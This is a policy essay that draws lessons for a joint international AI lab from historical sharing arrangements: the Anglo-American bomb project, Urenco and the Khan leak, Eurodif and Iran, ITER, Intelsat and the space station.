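The rules on information were less generous. Committee members and their close advisers could know everything, and scientists doing the same research could exchange results freely. But the committee would decide case by case what to share about the design and operation of the large plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium. These plants were the hardest part of the project to reproduce. Britain had a vote on use and onward transfer, but it had no bomb and no firm right to learn how to make the material for one.

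In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill went further, initialling a memorandum at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's family home. It said that full collaboration, for military and commercial purposes, would continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides agreed to end it. When Roosevelt died the following April, the American officials in charge had no authenticated copy, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for theirs. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill enclosed a photograph of it that a trusted officer had flown out.

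Neither Parliament nor Congress had approved the Quebec Agreement. Churchill told Parliament in April 1954 that the agreement had been too secret to reveal, so the question of ratification did not arise in either country (Hansard, 1954). A few days earlier, a former member of the War Cabinet had withdrawn a claim to have known about the agreement at the time (Hansard, 1954, separate entry).

### Congress ends the exchange

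In November 1945 the new American and British leaders, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, signed a short memorandum with King that called for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Truman and Attlee soon disagreed about what this meant. Britain had announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and it wanted American help with the designs. According to Arneson's summary for the State Department, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own work during the war and now had a right to the information. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise before he signed.

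Attlee also asked King to take a strong line, according to *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (1946). But the Canadian member of the joint committee had already sided with the Americans on another obstacle, arguing that the governments would have to register any new arrangement with the United Nations, where talks on international control of the bomb had begun.

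Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, often called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor. It banned exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. The Act made no exception for the wartime partners. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) gives the penalties for passing on restricted data, which included anything about making bombs or bomb material. Someone who did so to give a foreign nation an advantage could go to prison for 20 years, or face execution if they meant to injure the United States.

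There had been a warning. Truman recalls in *Control of Atomic Weapons* that Attlee had feared exactly this result. But Congress did not know what Roosevelt had promised. According to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no Act if the senators had seen the agreement. That may have been mostly politeness. Hewlett and Duncan report in *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, that when members of Congress first heard of the consent clause in May 1947, Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper were outraged that Britain had a veto over the American bomb. They wanted to make Britain give up its share of uranium from the Belgian Congo in return for financial help.

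The State Department refused to link the atomic talks with aid to Britain because it feared that a public dispute would endanger aid to all of Europe. But in November 1947 Forrestal noted, in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)*, that Senator Vandenberg would propose conditions on aid to Britain if the talks failed. This looks a lot like the hold-up problem, with Britain's need for aid used as leverage to obtain uranium and end its veto over American use of the bomb. Britain gave up the veto in January 1948.

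Later promises were no firmer. In December 1950, during the Korean War, Truman told Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Jessup (1950), in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*, records that Truman said no, because writing down a man's word did not make it any better. The next day Truman's advisers reminded him of the trouble with Congress, and the public statement promised only to keep Attlee informed. American officials treated the first promise as corrected and left it out of their account of the meeting. The British kept it in their own record but deleted it from the copy they gave the Americans.

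A joint lab in the United States would have the same weakness if members' access rested on a president's word. Ratifying a treaty would help, because Congress would at least know what it had approved. But a treaty would not remove the risk, since a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty in American courts.

### Did exclusion cause the British bomb?

Congress could end Britain's access to the project, but British scientists would keep what they had already learned. *What's the Context?* (2022), by the British government's historians, notes that the Americans expected Britain to be the next country able to build a bomb, because its scientists were coming home from the joint project. Engineers returning from a joint AI lab would likewise know the training recipes, even if their government never received the weights.

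On 8 January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build an atomic bomb. The ministers responsible for spending were not there, and the country could not afford the project. A former official later recalled Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin's view: "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." Britain tested its first bomb off the coast of Australia in October 1952.

British leaders had been moving towards a bomb since August 1945, although the timing of the decision makes the 1946 Act look like its cause. When Churchill said in Parliament in November 1945 that everyone already agreed Britain should make atomic bombs, nobody contradicted him. The government had also announced its plutonium reactors before Congress passed the Act. Ministers wanted independence, industrial benefits and protection against the Soviet Union. The official historian Margaret Gowing, quoted in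 *What's the Context?*, concluded that Britain could be sure of an atomic deterrent only by making its own. This was partly because the United States had excluded Britain, and partly because, before NATO, no alliance guaranteed American protection.

The Act also shut out Canada, which had uranium, a research reactor and scientists from the wartime project, yet Canada did not build a bomb. Exclusion alone was evidently not enough to make an ally build one. Canada had less ambition to be a great power than Britain did, and it could more safely assume that the United States would defend it.

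Better evidence comes from 1949, when the Americans offered Britain much of what it had wanted. They had resumed negotiations mainly because they needed uranium. A temporary arrangement in 1946 had split new ore equally, and by November 1947 Britain had 3,250 tons of uranium that it could not yet use, while the American plants were running short. The agreement of January 1948 gave the United States all the Congo's production for two years and gave Britain an exchange of information in nine areas, including health and safety and power reactor design, but not weapons.

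The Soviet Union's first atomic test, in August 1949, made the Americans readier to share. In September, Britain told them it could build and test weapons with its own resources and knowledge, according to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1949). In December, the Americans proposed that leading British scientists join their weapons programme with full access to information. Britain would keep two reactors and send their plutonium to the United States, which would send back finished bombs. An enclosure to *The American Secretary of the Combined Policy Committee to the British Secretary* (Arneson, 1949) gives the American reasoning that the scientists would achieve more by improving a large existing stockpile than by spending years building a small one at home.

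The British weapons chief, William Penney, agreed that this would be logical if the two countries were one. The British government accepted most of the plan but wanted some bombs in Britain, more in Canada available for its use, and the right to keep developing its own. Penney and a colleague also warned that Britain would eventually want its own weapons establishment, whatever it agreed to at the time.

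Better access would therefore probably have made the British programme smaller and later, but would not have prevented it. A joint lab that gave its members reliable access might likewise shrink their national programmes without ending them.

### Spies in the British mission and outside it

The talks were still unfinished on 2 February 1950, when American officials learned that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Fuchs, a German refugee who had become a British citizen, had worked with the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He volunteered to help the Soviet Union in 1942 and passed it information until 1949, according to The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*. In November 1947 he had gone to Washington with the British delegation to discuss which atomic secrets the three countries could safely publish.

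Fuchs is the strongest evidence for the American case against sharing. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, had argued in 1948 that Britain should not make plutonium or bombs, because secrets might leak or an invader might capture the plants. Donald Maclean, the British diplomat who told the Americans about Britain's weapons programme that March, was a Soviet agent like Fuchs.

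But three of the four known wartime spies at Los Alamos named by Carr and McGehee (2021) in *The fourth atomic spy* were American: Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Hall passed on important secrets before Fuchs did, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. Carr and McGehee judge that Fuchs's information was almost certainly the most useful, since he had played a major part in designing the bomb. Keeping the British out would probably have slowed the Soviet programme, but it would not have kept the project secret.

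The 1946 Act came too late to protect the bomb's design, which Fuchs had already handed over. It also helped push Britain towards a complete programme of its own, which gave Soviet intelligence a second set of laboratories to penetrate. Fuchs was head of theoretical physics at one of them, Harwell, when he fell under suspicion. Refusing a partner a copy of the joint model can similarly reduce the number of places that hold it but give spies another project to target, if the partner builds its own model.

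Hewlett and Duncan conclude that the Fuchs case ended any hope of a closely integrated programme, but that its chances were already doubtful. A second article by the government historians, *What's the Context?* (2020), adds that Britain was blamed less harshly because it was known that there were American spies too.

### Why sharing resumed

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 235* (1951) relaxed the law slightly by allowing some restricted data to go to other countries under strict conditions. The main change came in July 1958 with the Mutual Defence Agreement, under which the United States and Britain exchange weapons information, equipment and nuclear material. By then Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb. The agreement's preamble, published in the United Nations Treaty Series, notes that both countries had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. This wording mattered legally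 because American law now allowed the closest cooperation on weapons only with allies that had made such progress.

The order of events fits the idea that Britain regained access by showing that it could manage without American help. Sharing with Britain no longer created a new nuclear power, and the Americans could expect useful ideas in return. But the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 had also made American leaders keener to pool scientific effort with allies. The historian Baylis notes that President Eisenhower also thought the McMahon Act had been a mistake. France tested a bomb in 1960 and got no comparable agreement, so technical ability was not enough without political trust.

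The 1958 rule also had the awkward effect of making an ally build a bomb before it could get full help with building bombs. If the host of a joint lab gave copies only to members with strong models of their own, it would encourage the national programmes that the lab was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Missiles without warheads, bombs without codes

A 1959 amendment let Britain buy parts of American nuclear weapons and weapons systems, but not the warheads, the prime minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1959). Britain planned to buy Skybolt, an American missile for its bombers, but the United States cancelled it in 1962. After an angry meeting in the Bahamas, President Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles instead. Britain built the submarines and, in line with the 1959 terms, the warheads. It assigned the submarine force to NATO but could use it independently if its supreme national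 interests were at stake.

Trident replaced Polaris in the 1990s on similar terms. Britain takes its missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy, and American staff service them in Georgia. A British prime minister can order a launch without an American code. But Britain cannot make or overhaul the missiles, so if Washington ended the arrangement, the force would keep working for a time and then decline. Even the British warheads depend partly on the United States. Bush (2004), in *Message to the Congress of the United States from President Bush*, asked Congress to extend the provisions for transferring non-nuclear parts and nuclear material. The two governments renewed them again in 2014 and made them permanent in 2024.

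A member of a joint lab would be in much the same position as Britain if it could run its copy freely but relied on the lab for new versions. The British case suggests that a government can accept this dependence for decades if it trusts the supplier, though AI models become outdated faster than missiles.

The other compromise gave allies far less. Since the 1950s the United States has kept nuclear bombs at bases in other NATO countries. Allied pilots train to drop them, but American troops guard them and only the American president can authorize their use. For some years this control was fairly weak. Members of Congress who visited European bases in 1960 found allied aircraft ready to take off with American bombs on board and one American sentry on guard. The United States then fitted the bombs with coded locks so that an ally that seized one could not easily set it off.

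About 100 American nuclear bombs are thought to remain in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. The host countries get a visible American commitment and a voice in NATO's nuclear planning, but the United States keeps the design, the codes and the final decision on use. It can also withdraw the bombs, as it did from Greece in 2001. None of the five countries has built its own bomb, though American protection and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are probably much of the reason.

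For a joint lab, the equivalent would be encrypted weights in a member's data centre that the member could use only with the host's permission. The member could show that it had a copy on its own soil, but the host could still cut off its access.

### A design is not a bomb

The main weakness of the comparison is that a country with a bomb design still has to build the bomb. Britain knew a great deal about the bomb in January 1947 and still took almost six years to test one, largely because it had to build reactors and chemical plants to make the plutonium. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's information by 1945 and took about four years. Its first bomb was similar to the one dropped on Nagasaki, according to *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025). A thief or a member state that obtained the 2-terabyte example model would need about ten chips and could have it running the same day.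 Withholding a design gave the United States years to improve its weapons or change its mind, but a joint lab that lost control of its weights would have no such interval.

Chips are more like uranium when a state wants to train a successor to the model. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between 6 and 59. Governments that control those steps could slow an excluded member's national programme, much as a shortage of uranium ore would have slowed Britain's.

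A bomb also stays dangerous for much longer than a model stays at the frontier. Britain's 1952 bomb resembled the American design of 1945, but it still made Britain a nuclear power. If a government spent six years reproducing today's best model, anyone could download an equivalent by the time it finished. An excluded member of a joint lab would therefore gain less from a single national effort than Britain did, and lose more by missing each new version.

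## What did each member receive from joint civil nuclear projects?

Britain had to rely on secret promises about what it would receive from the atomic bomb project. The partners in three later nuclear projects settled this in advance, in treaties or contracts. Urenco, a company that enriches uranium, gave its founding states the technology. Eurodif, a rival company, offered its shareholders enriched uranium. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, gives its members the knowledge it generates. In a joint AI lab, these would roughly correspond to the model's weights, access to a centrally hosted model, and the training methods, respectively.

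### Urenco's shared centrifuge

In March 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo to pool their work on the gas centrifuge. The centrifuge spins uranium gas in a cylinder at very high speed, which pushes the slightly heavier uranium-238 towards the wall and leaves more uranium-235 near the middle. One centrifuge separates very little, so a plant passes the gas through many in a row. The same machines can make reactor fuel or, if the gas goes through enough of them, bomb material.

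Under the treaty in the UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), each state could take an equal share in the joint companies that would build and run the plants. The states also licensed their earlier inventions to these companies. A group with one expert from each country would judge how much each country's inventions had contributed to the first joint plant, and the companies would pay royalties accordingly. A joint AI lab could use a similar procedure to repay members that contributed more, since it cannot give them a bigger copy of the model.

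In return, each state gave up the right to exploit centrifuges commercially on its own. It had to offer any new commercial research to the joint companies first, and could go ahead alone only if they had not accepted within four months. The treaty also gave the states a claim to the product, because the companies had to meet every order from customers in a member state, provided that the state or its own firms supplied any missing funds. A Joint Committee with one representative from each government had to unanimously approve the sites of major plants and any transfer of information or equipment outside the three countries.

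Hibbs and Rengifo (2013) report in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* that Urenco came to run a plant in each founding country and to supply nearly 30% of the world market. West Germany and the Netherlands, neither of which had nuclear weapons, thus had machines on their own soil that could have made bomb material. The treaty forbade them to use the technology for that purpose, and inspectors checked that they complied. Neither has built a bomb in more than 50 years, although the arrangement is probably only part of the reason, as with the countries that host American bombs. This is the best nuclear evidence that a few well-chosen states can share a dangerous technology without misusing it themselves.

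A state could leave Urenco after ten years, with one year's notice. The rules on secrecy and peaceful use would still apply to it until the partners agreed on replacements. The treaty did not require a departing state to give back the technology, which would have been futile because its engineers would already have spent ten years building centrifuges.

### How the designs reached Pakistan

The technology leaked through a subcontractor. In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. He visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005), and later worked there briefly as a translator.

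In mid-1975 Khan asked an FDO photographer named Veerman to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. According to a Dutch government document in Officiële Bekendmakingen, Veerman told Dutch investigators about this in September 1976 and said he had been offered a free ticket to Pakistan more than once. Khan had left for a holiday in Pakistan at the end of 1975 and did not come back. A secret 1979 Dutch report, revealed by the broadcaster VPRO (2005), concluded that he could have collected everything FDO knew about centrifuges.

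Khan also knew which companies made the parts, and this knowledge may have been as useful to Pakistan as the drawings. An American diplomatic cable published by the National Security Archive reports a Dutch student's finding that a Tilburg company supplied Pakistan with 6,200 steel tubes for centrifuges in 1976 without an export licence. Pakistan's first centrifuge, the P-1, followed a Urenco design called CNOR. By about 1985 Pakistan had moved on to a second Urenco design, according to Arms Control Wonk (2006), and the P-1 became an export product. *The A.Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007) recounts Khan's 2004 admission that he had sold enrichment technology to other countries. The buyers included Iran and Libya.

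Norman Lamont, a junior energy minister, told the British Parliament that the partners' rules let citizens of a fourth country see confidential information only if the Joint Committee expressly agreed (Hansard (1979)). This should have stopped Khan, but the Dutch authorities never asked the committee about him and did not tell it that he had left for Pakistan. The treaty also required them to report a suspected leak "without delay", but the committee heard nothing until long afterwards. Britain had to ask for a report in April 1979, when the story was already in the press.

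The committee was only partly right to decide that the rules were adequate in principle and that the problem was how the states applied them, because the treaty made it easy to apply them badly. Each state enforced the rules on its own territory. If information leaked, the treaty left the investigation and any prosecution entirely to the state where the leak had happened, which had the most reason to be embarrassed. The committee could ask the national security agencies for reports at any time, but it began to require them regularly only after the Khan affair. The Dutch parliament received an adapted version of the investigation in 1980, and the ministries did not publish the original until December 2005, according to the page that presents the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005).

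A CIA request may also explain the silence. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975, said much later that the agency had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that it could follow him (Dawn). If this is true, the Dutch decision to cooperate with an outside intelligence service kept the other two partners from learning about a theft of their own technology. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but the conviction was later overturned (Expatica).

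Prompt reporting would still have helped a lot in 1976, because Pakistan needed years to buy what the drawings called for. The parts included British inverters, which supply centrifuges with electricity at the right frequency. Britain restricted their export only in November 1978, almost three years after Khan left. Tam Dalyell, the MP who pressed Lamont about the case, argued that officials would have understood the orders sooner if they had known about Khan. A joint lab that learned of a theft of weights even three days late would have no such purchases to block, because a state that stole them would probably already have the chips to run them.

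### Centrifuges in a black box

Urenco's founders later allowed their centrifuges into the United States and France but did not share the technology. Under this arrangement, known as black-box supply, the customer receives working machines but may not open them, copy them or learn how to build them.

The United States came first. A 1992 agreement with the three founding governments authorised a Urenco plant there and set the conditions for importing the technology, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014). The company first chose a site in Louisiana, abandoned it in 1998, and received a licence for New Mexico in 2006 (NRC's *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Facility Licensing*). The plant opened in 2010. Nephew and Clawson write in *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* (2025) that Americans have no access to the technology inside it. The United States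 hosts machines whose design it does not control, much as European countries host American bombs.

France accepted a black box mainly for economic reasons. It had built nuclear weapons but had never had centrifuges, and Eurodif's plant used an older process that needs about 50 times as much energy. Pintat (2005) reports in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères* that three of the four reactors next door were used only to power the plant. In 2003 the French state company Areva agreed to buy half of Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), the Urenco subsidiary that designs and makes the centrifuges. ETC remained the sole owner of the technology. Areva got a licence to use it, paid a royalty based on the capacity of the machines delivered, and planned to spend about €3 billion on a new plant, more than half of it on ETC's centrifuges.

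Under the Treaty of Cardiff, which the four governments signed in 2005, owning shares in ETC does not give a shareholder the right to see classified information (treaty text in UK Government, *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology*, 2007). But Urenco and Areva are each entitled to as many centrifuges as they certify that they need, and ETC may not favour one country's plants over another's. A customer that could not make its own centrifuges therefore had a treaty right to more of them. For a joint lab, the equivalent would be a right to receive every new version of the model on the same day as the other members.

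The treaty also corrects some of the failures in the Khan case. The treaty itself now contains the rule against showing secrets to citizens of other countries. A state that suspects a leak must promptly tell the committee and the other governments' security agencies, and later report what it found and what it has done to prevent another leak. However, the state where the leak occurred still runs the investigation.

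The boxes are not completely closed. Hibbs and Rengifo describe "gray" areas where ETC has shared some classified design information with people who assemble the centrifuges and with regulators who must confirm that a plant is safe, including a few people at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A government that hosts a sealed AI model would probably ask for similar exceptions, since its own safety testers would want to examine more than the model's answers.

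A black box protects the design of a machine but does not prevent misuse of the machine. The Treaty of Cardiff therefore also puts the French plant under permanent international inspection. In discussing proposals for a foreign-run enrichment plant in Iran, Nephew and Clawson argue that the United States should assume Iran could seize the centrifuges and use them. France and the United States posed less of this risk because both already had all the nuclear weapons they wanted and had little to gain from misusing a commercial plant.

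### Eurodif and the fuel that Iran never received

France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden founded Eurodif in 1973. The company was governed only by French law, whereas Urenco was backed by a treaty. France ran the plant, at Tricastin, and the partners helped pay for it and bought enriched uranium from it, but they did not get the technology. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* notes that this reduced the risk of a leak but made it hard for the partners to make informed decisions, such as whether to invest in a new process. If members of a joint lab had only central access, they might find it similarly hard to vote sensibly on the next training run.

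Sweden soon sold its 10% share to Iran, then ruled by the Shah. Iran held the share indirectly. Barzashka, in *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, quotes a 1977 American report which says that Iran owned 40% of a company called Sofidif, which in turn owned 25% of Eurodif:

0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10

France owned the other 60% of Sofidif, so Iran's say in Eurodif depended on a company that France controlled. Iran also lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974 to build the plant, which entitled it to buy 10% of the output, and in 1977 it paid another $180 million for future enrichment. Eurodif later supplied almost 100 reactors, so a tenth of its output might have fuelled about ten.

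The plant started work in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. Ayatollah Khomeini had little interest in nuclear power at first, and Iran cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. It then asked for its loan back with interest. France replied that Iran owed money for the enrichment the Shah had ordered. French companies that had lost business went to court to seize the loan repayments, according to the summary of *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (2021). MEES's *Financial and Banking News* (1987) reports that France repaid $330 million of the loan and that the Iranian parliament approved international arbitration in May 1987. The two sides settled only at the end of 1991.

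Iran recovered $1.6 billion in total. American prices had risen about 2.8 times since 1974, so the money was worth roughly 60% of what Iran had lent. Even a full refund would be poor compensation for a member of a joint lab, because the member would go without the model it had paid for, and many later ones, during a 12-year dispute.

By 1991 Iran had changed its mind about nuclear power and demanded the uranium under the old contract. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran kept its shares in Eurodif, but Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained that the shares gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. United Nations sanctions also blocked Iran's dividends.

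Iranian officials still cite Eurodif as proof that they cannot rely on foreign suppliers. They omit that Iran cancelled first, and that in 1991 it had no working power reactor that could have used the fuel. France's refusal did not start the secret enrichment programme either, since Iran's dealings with Khan's network began in 1987. Nephew and Clawson suspect that Iranian leaders also wanted to keep the option of building a weapon. Whatever Iran's motives, the case shows how little a claim to output is worth once the host and the member are in dispute. The plant was in France, French law applied, and each argument about who had broken the contract could delay delivery for years.

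The other partners had no comparable quarrel with France, so a right to the product was a reasonable bargain for them. The Shah's government had good relations with France when it lent the money. A government considering joining a lab with central access therefore has to guess whether it will be in Iran's position or the other partners' position 20 years later.

Iran lost its claim to Eurodif's enriched uranium but acquired centrifuges based on technology stolen from Urenco, the other enrichment company. By the time France refused to deliver the uranium, it could no longer assume that refusing would leave Iran unable to enrich its own.

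### ITER's equal share of the knowledge

ITER's members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The reactor is meant to show that fusing hydrogen nuclei can release much more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. The EU, as host, pays about 45% of the construction cost, and the other six contribute about 9% each, mostly by making parts at home and shipping them to France.

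The ITER Agreement, signed in 2006, has an annex on information and intellectual property. Whoever makes an invention while working on ITER owns it but must license it to all the other members. For publicly funded fusion research, the licence is free and irrevocable, and a member may pass it on to laboratories in its own territory. For commercial fusion power, the owner may charge but must offer the other members terms as good as those it gives anyone else. The annex gives more protection to what companies knew before they joined, especially their trade secrets.

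A member that pays 9% of the cost can therefore use everything the project invents. The EU pays five times as much for the same rights, but it also gets the building work, the jobs and the reactor. Members cared a great deal about these benefits. When Japan gave up its bid to host ITER in 2005, it received in return extra staff posts, a share of Europe's contracts and European money for fusion research in Japan. The members could share the knowledge equally because they had other benefits to bargain over. A joint AI lab has some of these too, such as data centres and contracts, but the model's weights would probably be worth much more than the building work.

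Equal sharing was also easier because fusion knowledge is not very dangerous or, so far, very profitable. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had published most of their research on this kind of reactor by 1958. A member that learns how to build ITER's magnets does not gain a weapon, and the agreement limits the technology to peaceful use. Nobody yet sells electricity from fusion, so no member gives up a profitable lead by sharing. A state that wanted to use the knowledge alone would need billions of euros and a decade or more to build a reactor, whereas a centrifuge was valuable and dangerous as soon as it worked.

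ITER has also survived a much worse political break than most projects could expect. Russia remained a member and kept delivering parts after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The other members needed those parts, and no one had a finished product to withhold. In such a break, the same members seem very unlikely to keep sending one another the weights of a model that could hack into power grids.

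### Where the comparison with AI fails

| Arrangement | What the member received | Nearest equivalent in a joint AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Urenco's founders | Centrifuge technology and a plant at home | The weights |
| Plants in the United States and France | Centrifuges they could use but not copy | Weights that a member can run but not read |
| Eurodif | A right to buy enriched uranium | Central access |
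| ITER | Licences to the project's inventions | Training methods |

The biggest difference, which already limited Belfield's fuel comparison, is that reactors use up enriched uranium, whereas running a model does not use up its weights. The quantity of stolen fuel therefore limits the damage it can do, but a thief needs to steal the weights only once.

For a member worried about being cut off, however, uranium has an advantage over central access. Eurodif's customers could prepare for a quarrel with France by storing several years' worth of fuel, but customers of an API cannot store answers to questions they have not yet thought of. A copy of the weights can be kept like a stockpile, and although it becomes outdated, using it does not deplete it.

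Countries worried about their fuel supply can also turn to a neutral reserve. The IAEA has had one in Kazakhstan since 2019, started with $50 million from an American non-profit and the investor Warren Buffett. Iran kept running its centrifuges despite the reserve. A joint lab could similarly ask a neutral country to run the model for any member that the host had cut off. But unlike a fuel bank, which holds only fuel, that country would need the model's weights, which would create another copy to guard.

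Central access also reveals more of the technology than Eurodif's deliveries did, because API users can try to distil the model. Eurodif's customers could not learn how to build an enrichment plant by studying a fuel pellet.

Centrifuge technology is also only loosely comparable to model weights. Urenco's founders knew how their machines worked and could design better ones, but a government that has only the weights cannot do the same with its model. It is closer to the operator of the plant in New Mexico, which depends on ETC for new machines, except that the government can copy the weights. To give its members what Urenco gave its founders, a joint lab would also have to share its training methods.

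## What did partners receive in joint space and aircraft programmes?

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought drew on for its draft treaty, promised its members technical knowledge. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites.

### Who made use of Intelsat's patents?

According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Intelsat's members received satellite links, a return on their capital, free access to inventions and technical data, and the right to run their own ground stations. Their companies could also win contracts in proportion to each country's investment, but only if they matched their competitors on price and quality. Intelsat owned the satellites, and no member received one. Comsat, an American company, managed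 them. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing passed without its agreement. Important decisions also needed some allied votes.

Under Intelsat's permanent rules, which took effect in 1973, a company that invented something under an Intelsat contract kept the patent but had to disclose the invention to Intelsat without charge. Intelsat could then share it with any member and with companies in that member's country. Recipients could use it free of charge for Intelsat's own satellites and ground stations, but had to agree fair terms with the owner for any other use, such as a national satellite. A joint lab could adopt the same rule for its training methods, so that a member's engineers could use them free of charge to improve the joint model but would have to pay to use them in a model of their own.

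The right to information applied even under American export controls. Rostow (1967), in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)*, told officials that they could refuse satellite technology, or a launch, to a country that would use it to undermine a single global system. The policy covered engineering drawings and manufacturing methods, but it exempted whatever the 1964 agreement obliged Intelsat to disclose. Forethought notes, however, that arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get information about American military satellites.

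Members found it much harder to turn this information into an industry. CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), an intelligence memorandum, reports that companies outside the United States got none of the work on Intelsat's first generation of satellites, 3% on the second and 6% on the third. Their share rose to somewhere between 28% and 37% on the fourth. But around 1972 Intelsat was still spending 92% of its money in the United States, which had supplied 52% of the capital. The work that each dollar of investment brought home was:

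United States: 92 ÷ 52 = 1.77

All other members: 8 ÷ 48 = 0.17

Each dollar the United States put in therefore returned about ten times as much work as a dollar from anyone else. The rule on price and quality favoured companies that already knew how to build satellites, and nearly all of those were American. In *Statements of Committee IV of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), Poland's observer complained that countries whose industries could not win contracts "pay twice" for being behind. India proposed compensating those countries with technical assistance.

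The CIA thought the Europeans' larger share of the fourth generation came at least partly from a satellite that France and West Germany were building for themselves. If so, they learned more from building a satellite than from reading about other people's inventions. A joint lab that wants its members to learn how to train models would probably have to put their engineers on the training team, since documents might not be enough.

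Members later got better terms because the 1964 agreement was temporary and required new negotiations. From 1973, permanent rules capped the American vote at 40%, and Intelsat took over management from Comsat by 1979. The permanent rules still prevented members from claiming damages if service stopped. A member that left received the assessed value of its investment, paid over time, but no satellite. A joint lab could also start with temporary terms, but members that waited nine years for better ones would miss many generations of models.

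### The space station's need-to-know rule

The partners in the International Space Station agreed to share less. The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European states signed the station's main agreement in 1998. Each partner owns the modules it supplies. Europe and Japan each kept 51% of the use of their own laboratories, and most of the rest went to NASA, the American space agency, in return for power, transport and other services.

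Under Article 19, a partner must hand over the technical data that both sides consider necessary for the recipient's job on the station, unless its own national laws forbid this. Data needed to connect modules and keep the crew safe normally carries no restrictions. If the recipient needs detailed designs, manufacturing data or software for these purposes, the supplier can mark them. The recipient may then have to use them only for the station and get written permission before passing them on. These duties continue after a partner leaves, unless a withdrawal agreement changes them.

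Article 21 of the agreement also determines whose patent law applies in orbit. An invention made in a module counts as made in the country that registered the module, so something an American astronaut invents in the Japanese laboratory counts as made in Japan. A treaty could similarly treat a member's team at a joint lab as working at home for patent purposes.

The partners could keep most of their designs to themselves because the International Space Station consists of separate modules. Japan can run its laboratory without knowing how to build a Russian docking port. By contrast, training a model mixes every member's data and ideas into the same weights, so no member can take only its own part or keep that part from the others.

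Canada supplied the station's robotic arm, which the other partners cannot do without, and agreed to hand over its designs if it left. If Canada withdraws, Article 28 requires it to ensure that the United States can keep using the arm, and to provide any drawings, software, spares and tools needed for this. Canada would receive compensation. A joint lab might need a similar clause for a member that supplied an essential data set or piece of software, so that its departure did not stop the next training run.

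### The launch that came with conditions

France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to build two communications satellites, called Symphonie, and to split the costs and contracts equally. No European rocket could yet put the satellites into the high orbit they needed, so in 1968 the partners asked NASA to launch them.

NASA offered to launch the Symphonie satellites for a fee, provided both sides could agree they were experimental. According to Venditti's *Europeanization of Space* (2019), this meant that the satellites could not carry regular commercial or government traffic. The United States had some reason for suspicion. French officials publicly called Symphonie an experiment, but a CIA memorandum reports that they had privately described it as the first stage of a working system. Symphonie's managers took NASA's condition to mean that the United States would not launch any European satellite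 that went into regular service.

France and West Germany planned to launch the Symphonie satellites on a European rocket, Europa II, and cut each satellite's transmitting antennas from three to two to fit the rocket's limits. Europa II exploded soon after its first launch in November 1971, and the European governments cancelled it in 1973. The Soviet Union said it could not launch Symphonie before 1976. France and West Germany finally accepted the experimental label in June 1974, and American rockets launched the satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* reports that the contract allowed experimental and humanitarian uses but no commercial ones.

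Europe decided to build its own rocket, Ariane, in July 1973. The rocket first flew on 24 December 1979 and later won most of the world's commercial launch business.

The American terms made Ariane easier to justify. In October 1970 the State Department wrote that the United States would launch a European satellite as long as Intelsat did not vote against it. The Europeans took this to mean they needed only a little over a third of the votes. Four months later the department explained that they needed two-thirds in favour. European negotiators, who were being asked to join NASA's next big programme, could reasonably wonder whether the rule would change again before they had a satellite to launch.

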